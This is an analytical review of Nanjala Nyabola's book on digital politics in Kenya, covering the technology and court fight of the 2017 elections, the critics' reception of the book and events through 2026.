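After counting the ballots by hand, officials at each polling station wrote the totals on a form called 34A, typed them into the tablet and scanned the form. The tablet was then to send the typed totals and the scan together to the constituency and national tallying centres, so that changing a figure on the way would leave a mismatch. Kura Yangu Sauti Yangu, a coalition of Kenyan civil society groups, reported in its *KYSY Election Data Update* (2017) that the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC), which runs Kenya's elections, had said the "submit"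 button would appear only after the form was scanned. If the typed number and the form disagreed, the form would count.

Nyabola reports 40,883 tablets. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017) gives the same number of polling stations, which would mean one tablet per station. By some estimates she cites, the 2017 election was the most expensive in African history, at $28 per capita, before a rerun that cost another $12 million.

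The preparations went badly. Nobody tested the system properly under field conditions, and a third of the servers failed days before the vote. At the end of July, Chris Msando, a senior IEBC technology manager, was found tortured and murdered.

### August: the numbers without the forms

Voting on 8 August was calm, and EU observers rated it well run in 93% of the stations they visited. The IEBC's public display showed totals almost immediately, but without many of the forms that were supposed to support them.

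Despite the IEBC's assurance, the software let officials with a weak signal send only the typed numbers. About 30,000 of the 40,883 forms were online the next day. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Interim Statement* (2017) attributes the missing forms mainly to network coverage and configuration. On 11 August the IEBC declared Kenyatta the winner by 8.2 million votes to 6.8 million, before it had published all the forms. It published the last of them after the deadline for challenging the result in court.

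Nyabola watched the count of rejected ballots on the live display climb to 400,454, but the final, verified figure was 81,000. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the IEBC disowned the displayed numbers and called them "statistics", and Nyabola concludes that they "had nothing to do with the vote".

That goes too far, because most of the gap came from a data-entry mistake. EU Election Observation Mission analysts, who put the display's total slightly higher, at 406,249, found that staff at 677 polling stations had typed the number of registered voters into the box for rejected ballots. Those entries added 289,968 false rejections, about nine-tenths of the gap. The software blocked any entry with more valid votes than registered voters, but it lacked a check on valid and rejected votes combined that would have caught the mistake. The candidates' totals on the display differed little from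 the declared result. The IEBC made the mistake look worse by not explaining it.

Kenyans on Twitter photographed the results posted at polling stations and compared them with the broadcast figures, which deSouza credits with helping to hold the process to account. A court had ruled in June that results announced at polling stations were final, so each posted sheet was evidence. A photograph could show that a particular figure had changed, but a scattered collection of them was not enough to show who had won nationally.

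More systematic checks supported the official result. A network of Kenyan observer groups with some 8,300 observers ran a parallel count that confirmed it. EU analysts checked a sample of 1,558 forms and found arithmetic problems in 2.3% and altered figures in 3%, with no pattern that helped either candidate.

### The annulment

On 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the presidential election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days. The majority's reasoning depended on election records. hbriefs' case summary, *Raila Amolo Odinga & Ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, quotes a passage about a letter of 15 August in which the IEBC admitted that it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 polling stations, representing up to 3.5 million votes. Kenyatta's margin was 1.4 million. Because the IEBC held the records, the judges required it to prove that it had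 followed the law, and it failed.

The court had also ordered the IEBC to open its servers, but the commission withheld the logs that could have proved or disproved Odinga's claim of hacking. The judges said this left them no option but to accept that either somebody had broken into the system or officials had interfered with the data themselves, according to the Daily Nation's *Key points in Supreme Court presidential petition judgement*.

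The court inferred this from a refusal, not from technical evidence. No one showed the court that a break-in had occurred, and EU observers who examined logs produced by Odinga's side did not think they were evidence of one. The judges annulled the election because of how the IEBC ran it, without finding that Odinga had won.

### October: better technology, worse election

Kenyatta's supporters accused the court of stealing their victory, and his party changed the election laws in the middle of the contest. Roselyn Akombe, an IEBC commissioner, fled the country after death threats. The commission's chairman said he could not guarantee a credible vote. Odinga withdrew on 10 October and called for a boycott, and some of his supporters attacked election staff. Two days before the vote, somebody shot and wounded the deputy chief justice's driver. The next day, too few judges came to court to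 hear a request to delay the vote.

William Ruto, Kenyatta's deputy, had assured foreign correspondents that Kenya was "not one of those countries where people win elections by 99%". On 30 October the IEBC declared Kenyatta the winner with 98% of the vote.

Nyabola's figures for the rerun mostly match those of the EU observers, who give Kenyatta 98.27% of the vote. She puts turnout at 37.99%, about a percentage point below their 38.84%. She puts August turnout at 79.5% and they put it at 77.48%, but their count of 15,593,050 voters on a register of 19,611,423 gives her figure. More than half of the people who voted in August stayed away from the rerun. In Mombasa, an opposition stronghold, turnout fell from 59% to 14%, and no vote took place in 25 constituencies in the west.

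She is less reliable on the technology. She writes that the IEBC did not use results from the KIEMS tablets in October, and that it only went digital in putting copies of the forms online. In fact, the tablets identified 96.2% of voters by their fingerprints and sent in the scanned forms. The IEBC did drop the typed totals, because it had no time to reconfigure the tablets for extra candidates. By the day of the declaration, 37,187 forms were online, covering nearly every station that had opened.

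Kura Yangu Sauti Yangu (2017) still reported contradictions between the streamed results and the posted forms, and people shared photographs of forms that they said someone had altered to inflate the turnout. EU analysts found 19 forms in Garissa County where an extra digit had added between 100 and 400 votes. Outsiders could spot these digits because the IEBC had published its data this time. The opposition was boycotting the election and had agents at only one of the 105 stations where observers checked, so there was often nobody present to object.

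Police shot protesters after both votes. Nyabola says more than 100 people died in connection with the elections that year. She told IDS that activists used WhatsApp to document police going from door to door, until the police could no longer deny it.

The two votes, eleven weeks apart, are close to a test of what election technology can do. Transmission was much better in October than in August, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the second result. Yet the second election had less legitimacy than the first, because half the country's politicians had stopped taking part. The EU observers wrote that "technology cannot replace trust". The Carter Center's *2017 Kenya General and Presidential Elections* (2018) called the elections "a major setback" for Kenyan democracy, citing leaders' attacks on the courts and the electoral commission.

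Nyabola calls Kenya's digital election "an enormous flop", and it did fail to produce a result that both sides would accept. But the technology made missing forms impossible to hide, because the law required a scanned form from every polling station, and in September a court was willing to act on that. Nyabola writes that optimists about technology "underestimated the tenacity" of politicians who manipulate elections. The optimists also relied on a commission that would not open its logs and on judges whom politicians could threaten, and new tablets did not solve either problem.

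## How reviewers and scholars received the book, and where they differ

Almost everyone who reviewed *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* recommended it. The political scientist Kim Yi Dionne picked it for a summer reading series on African politics and wrote, in a review carried by Good Authority, that it exceeded her expectations. Oluwayemisi Adebanjo's review (*Book Reviews*, *African Studies Quarterly*, 2019) makes no criticisms. Reviewers who do object usually do so in a sentence or two near the end, without arguing the point through.

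Kenyan and foreign readers tended to like different things about the book. The reviewer for Business Daily, a Nairobi newspaper, was glad that for once "Kenya on its own was important enough" to be the focus. The Republic's reviewer, who is active in Kenyan life online, had expected an academic who would ignore Kenyans and address a Western audience, but found some of the reviewer's own unspoken fears expressed in the feminist chapters. Green recommended the book to Oxfam's readers as an introduction to Kenyan society, and Dionne thought Americans could use it to compare how people treat old and new media.

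### Is it an optimistic book?

Nation's reviewer, who teaches literature at the University of Nairobi, calls the book "a very optimistic take" on what the digital world can do, and thinks the title suggests this too. As a counterexample, the reviewer cites the Arab uprisings of 2011, which people once credited to social media but which, in the reviewer's judgement, had changed little. That is too harsh on Tunisia, which by 2019 had a new constitution and competitive elections. The reviewer is more convincing in arguing that connections are poor or expensive in much of Kenya, that governments can switch the internet off, and that people online can be undemocratic themselves when they shout down anyone who disagrees.

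Green also finds the conclusion "broadly optimistic", although he thinks the technology's effect on Kenya is still "in the balance". Dionne calls the book balanced. DeSouza, in the London School of Economics review, says Nyabola is hopeful about Kenya's digital spaces but rejects the naive view that more technology means more democracy.

Nation's reviewer quotes Nyabola's view that the truth about whether technology is good or bad for politics lies "somewhere down the middle". Nyabola writes that some people pay to spread misinformation, while groups such as Siasa Place use the same platforms to inform the public. Green quotes a passage in which Kenyans use technology built for the West to "chart their own political destiny, for better or worse". Nyabola is confident that Kenyans will act for themselves, but she leaves the outcome open. A reader can easily mistake her confidence for a belief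 that they will succeed.

When Tony Roberts interviewed Nyabola for IDS in 2019, he asked whether she was optimistic. "I think, overall, I'm apprehensive," she said. She feared that Kenya was heading towards mass surveillance by a government that did not have its citizens' interests at heart. But whenever she was about to resign herself to this, she would see some act of solidarity that changed her mind, such as activists building websites to record police killings and name the officers responsible. She laughed and accepted Roberts's suggestion that this sounded like "pessimism of the intellect", the first half of a motto associated with the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, whose second half is "optimism of the will".

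Nyabola's answer describes the book better than "very optimistic" does. Nation's review says little about the 2017 election, and she considers the chapter on that election less hopeful than the early ones.

### Is description enough?

Business Daily reports that Nyabola calls the book descriptive rather than prescriptive. The paper's reviewer considers this a strength because Nyabola does not lecture people about what they should have done. Nation's reviewer wanted more, and thinks the book has no concrete answer to how Kenyans can speak so freely online and still live under a political system that "remains so undemocratic".

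Nyabola explains at length why politicians resist change and why the press did not stop them, but she does not explain when citizens win and when they lose. She told IDS that she meant to end the book at a point where she did not know what would happen next.

Nyabola's cases suggest, though she does not state it as a rule, that public pressure worked best when the target had little to lose by giving way. CNN could change a banner, and prosecutors could bring a rape case to trial without any politician losing power. Members of parliament did nothing in response to We Are 52%, whose demands would have required them to give up seats.

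Dionne compares the book with Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas*, which does offer a theory of this kind. Tufekci argues that online tools let a protest grow very large before its members have learned to make decisions together. A march that once took months to organise might now take days, so a government can infer less from its size about what the marchers can do next. Nyabola comes close to this argument when she warns that an online movement with no offline part may end as noise, but she doesn't say what the offline part must be able to do.

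In his German-language review, *Die euro-nordatlantische Demokratiekrise als Kehrseite der Krise postkolonialer Selbstbestimmung* (2021), Eric Otieno Sumba reads the book as democratic theory, alongside works by Achille Mbembe and Partha Chatterjee, two theorists of postcolonial politics. He takes from all three the idea that the crisis of democracy in Europe and North America is the other side of a much older crisis in postcolonial states, which have always had the problems that now alarm Western democracies.

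In Sumba's reading, Nyabola has theoretical reasons for writing about citizens instead of institutions, because accounts of African institutions tend to cast every state as developing, at war or recovering from war. He also distinguishes two ways she uses the term "digital democracy". She uses it to question whether technology brings democracy by itself, and also as an ideal, for instance to argue for better internet access in neglected regions. This distinction may explain some of the disagreement over her optimism, since a writer can support the ideal while doubting that technology alone will achieve it.

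Sumba's argument is a good reason for political theorists to read the book, but he draws his general account of democracy mostly from Mbembe and Chatterjee. He uses Nyabola mainly for evidence about Kenya, including the harm done by Cambridge Analytica, which he accepts without the doubts other scholars have raised.

On remedies, The Republic's reviewer asks where political campaigns' use of advertising technology should stop. Nyabola has not specified a limit. She described to IDS how Germany had made Facebook and Twitter give way, but said she did not know how African countries could protect their own people as well. She did want more people from the humanities, psychology and sociology in discussions of technology.

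Her aims have since grown larger. In Amnesty International's *Nanjala Nyabola über digitalen Kolonialismus* (2026), an interview in German, she says that decolonising the digital world means questioning the foundations of unjust systems, and that including more people in them is not enough. She rejects the idea that the technology companies' power is permanent, pointing out that in 1955 the British government believed it would never leave Kenya, which became independent eight years later. The example shows that people can be badly wrong about what will last, but ending British rule took a war and years of political organising, and she doesn't describe what could end a technology company's power.

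### What a book about Twitter leaves out

DeSouza makes the most specific criticisms. She wanted a fuller account of local-language media, and of the plays, fiction and music that Nyabola mentions in passing. She also wanted Nyabola to explain who the "super users" were and how they had shaped Kenyans on Twitter, and to compare the platforms and their ties to offline politics systematically.

Nyabola has largely conceded the point about local languages. She told IDS that she would have liked more room in the book for what local-language radio can teach people about social media. According to Ataguba (2025), in *Tanja Bosch and Tony Roberts, eds. Digital Citizenship in Africa*, her closing chapter in that 2023 collection examines how the dominance of English shuts people out of digital citizenship. The chapter takes up a weakness in her own evidence, since most of the tweets she studied were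 in English.

In *Digital (Dis)order, Twitter Hashtags, and the Performance of Politics in Kenya*, the Kenyan media scholar George Ogola partly answers deSouza's question about super users. He finds that a few well-known bloggers, activists, politicians, celebrities, journalists and news organisations decide which conversations spread on Kenyan Twitter, and so which ones the newspapers pick up. This complicates Nyabola's account of the internet as a substitute for a captured press, because online conversations still depend partly on journalists and news organisations.

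Ogola also shows how less prominent users get round this hierarchy. Many attach their complaints to loose, funny hashtags that nobody owns, such as #BoraUhai, Swahili for "as long as there is life", which gamblers used to say after losing their money. When Liberia's president announced free university tuition, a Kenyan shared the news and added that for Kenyans it was just *bora uhai*. Kenyan readers knew the tweet was about their own president, but it was harder to punish because it did not name him.

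There is more support for Nyabola's choice to focus on Twitter. Ogola cites a 2020 survey in which 89% of Kenyan social media users were on WhatsApp, about 82% on Facebook and only 34% on Twitter. But the same survey found that Kenyans used Twitter mainly for civic and political debate, so it was a sensible place to study public argument. The comparison deSouza asked for would still help explain elections, because a rumour in a family WhatsApp group may change more votes than a debate among people who follow politics closely.

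A different gap appears in Stephanie Diepeveen's *Searching for a New Kenya*, a study of political talk in Mombasa. In 2014 she sat in on the open-air debates that form every day on street corners and beside bus stops. At one near a market, a chairman kept order and the evening followed a routine. Other men there mocked an older Luo man as "old" and a "fool" for saying that government salaries were too high, until he walked out.

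A young man at the same gathering belonged to a Facebook group that friends had set up that January as a mock parliament. It grew from 200 members to more than 1,000 in six months. Diepeveen observes that age, gender and a confident voice mattered less there, and that members got attention by writing well, posting often or causing controversy. They still suspected one another of working for politicians, partly because some of them knew each other offline. She asks why Kenyan political argument keeps returning to ethnicity and patronage even though there are now more places to argue. Nyabola's evidence from Twitter is not enough to answer that question, because people were having many of the same arguments at the bus stop.

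### Its standing among scholars

Nyabola spoke about the book at several British universities, including an IDS seminar at Sussex on 4 February 2019, the Oxford talk that month and one at the University of Cambridge. Mohammad Amir Anwar chose it as one of the five best books on digital Africa. His list, in Five Books' *Books by Nanjala Nyabola*, also includes studies of internet cafés in Ghana, African start-ups and China's role in the African internet. Hers is the only book on the list about a single country's politics.

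The book received less attention in academic journals, where Adebanjo and Sumba wrote two of the few reviews. Its clearest link to later research is through Roberts, who posted about it chapter by chapter and later edited the 2023 collection with Tanja Bosch. Ataguba criticised that collection for concentrating on social media and said it needs more on rural and marginalised people. Both criticisms would apply to Nyabola's book too.

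Other scholars' work on the same subject, however, does not show that the book influenced them. Ogola writes about the same hashtag community and, like Nyabola, traces its habits to older Kenyan customs, but he does not cite her. Diepeveen did her fieldwork four years before the book came out. Invitations and recommendations show that specialists took Nyabola seriously, but they are weaker evidence that her idea of a collision between digital and analogue politics has changed how other scholars work.

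### What has happened in Kenya since

In 2022 the IEBC addressed one of the worst failures of the 2017 election by putting scans of the polling-station forms on a public website within days, so newspapers and volunteers could add up the votes themselves. Four of the seven commissioners disowned the result shortly before the chairman declared William Ruto the winner. Odinga challenged the result, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Open data let anyone check the count, which is more than Nyabola's last chapter might lead a reader to expect, but the losing side and the dissenting commissioners still did not trust the declaration.

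The June 2024 protests against a Finance Bill that would have raised taxes were a larger test. Kambua (2026), in *Kenya's 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights*, describes how young Kenyans used digital tools to explain legislation in simple terms and social media to coordinate demonstrations. Ruto withdrew the bill the day after protesters broke into parliament.

Ogola had argued that social media's importance in Kenya did not lie in its capacity to create mass movements or force institutional change. The 2024 protests are a strong counterexample, and his own chapter describes a small forerunner of them. When the activist Okiya Omtatah went to court over the 2018 Finance Bill, supporters used the hashtag #OmtataNiWetu to raise hundreds of thousands of shillings for him through M-Pesa. In 2024 people also went into the streets, adding the offline action that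 Nyabola says a hashtag needs.

The state's response also fits her account. Kambua lists online threats, arrests, abductions, unlawful surveillance and internet disruptions. In May 2025 police arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer who had built a website for emailing objections to that year's Finance Bill, and prosecutors charged her under the cybercrimes law that Nyabola had criticised in 2018. A magistrate threw out the case. In June Albert Ojwang, a teacher and blogger, died in police custody after officers arrested him over a post about a deputy police chief.

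The disruptions of 2024 weaken two explanations for why Kenya left the internet on in 2017. Nyabola suspected that too many public services depended on it, and deSouza thought the government's wish to look liberal and "high-tech" protected online debate. Both considerations may still discourage a shutdown, but neither guarantees that a frightened government won't order one.

By 2026 the state was focusing on the streets. On 25 June, the second anniversary of the storming of parliament, police put up roadblocks on the main routes into Nairobi and sealed off the centre. Felix Idongesit Oyosoro, in allAfrica's *Bringing Guns and Tanks to a Knife Fight* (2026), calls this "pre-emptive territorial denial", meaning that police prevent a crowd from forming rather than disperse it. The western city of Kisumu stayed calm on 7 July, the annual day of protest known as Saba Saba. Organisers cited security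 concerns, according to allAfrica's *'We Fear for Our Lives'* (2026). A survey reported by Okumu Modachi, in *Kenyans fear protests as arrests, police violence curb freedoms*, found that fear of arrest and violence kept many people from demonstrating.

Gathanga Ndung'u (2026), in *This book was born in the streets*, writes that Kenyans documented the uprisings of 2024 and 2025 as they happened, in memes, music, murals and essays, but that this was not enough to "tilt the scale from the state to the masses". This is close to Nyabola's view of 2017, when Kenyans recorded what the police did but could not stop it. Ndung'u leaves out the withdrawn bill, which was a defeat for the government.

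Kambua's finding that Kenyans still trust the mainstream media more than social media for information fits the book less well. Nyabola may be right that the press's silence in 2008 sent people online, but many of them evidently did not give up on the press permanently. Journalists also face some of the same pressure as bloggers. The Media Council of Kenya has identified more than 20 laws with provisions that threaten reporting, privacy or access to information.

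Kenya votes again in August 2027. In a report launched in October 2026, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state body that works against ethnic conflict, described social media as the place where election violence begins and spreads. Nyabola has similar worries about WhatsApp, though a government could also use such a finding to justify cutting off internet access. Temporary court orders forbid the state and the mobile operators to shut down the internet, and a final ruling is pending.
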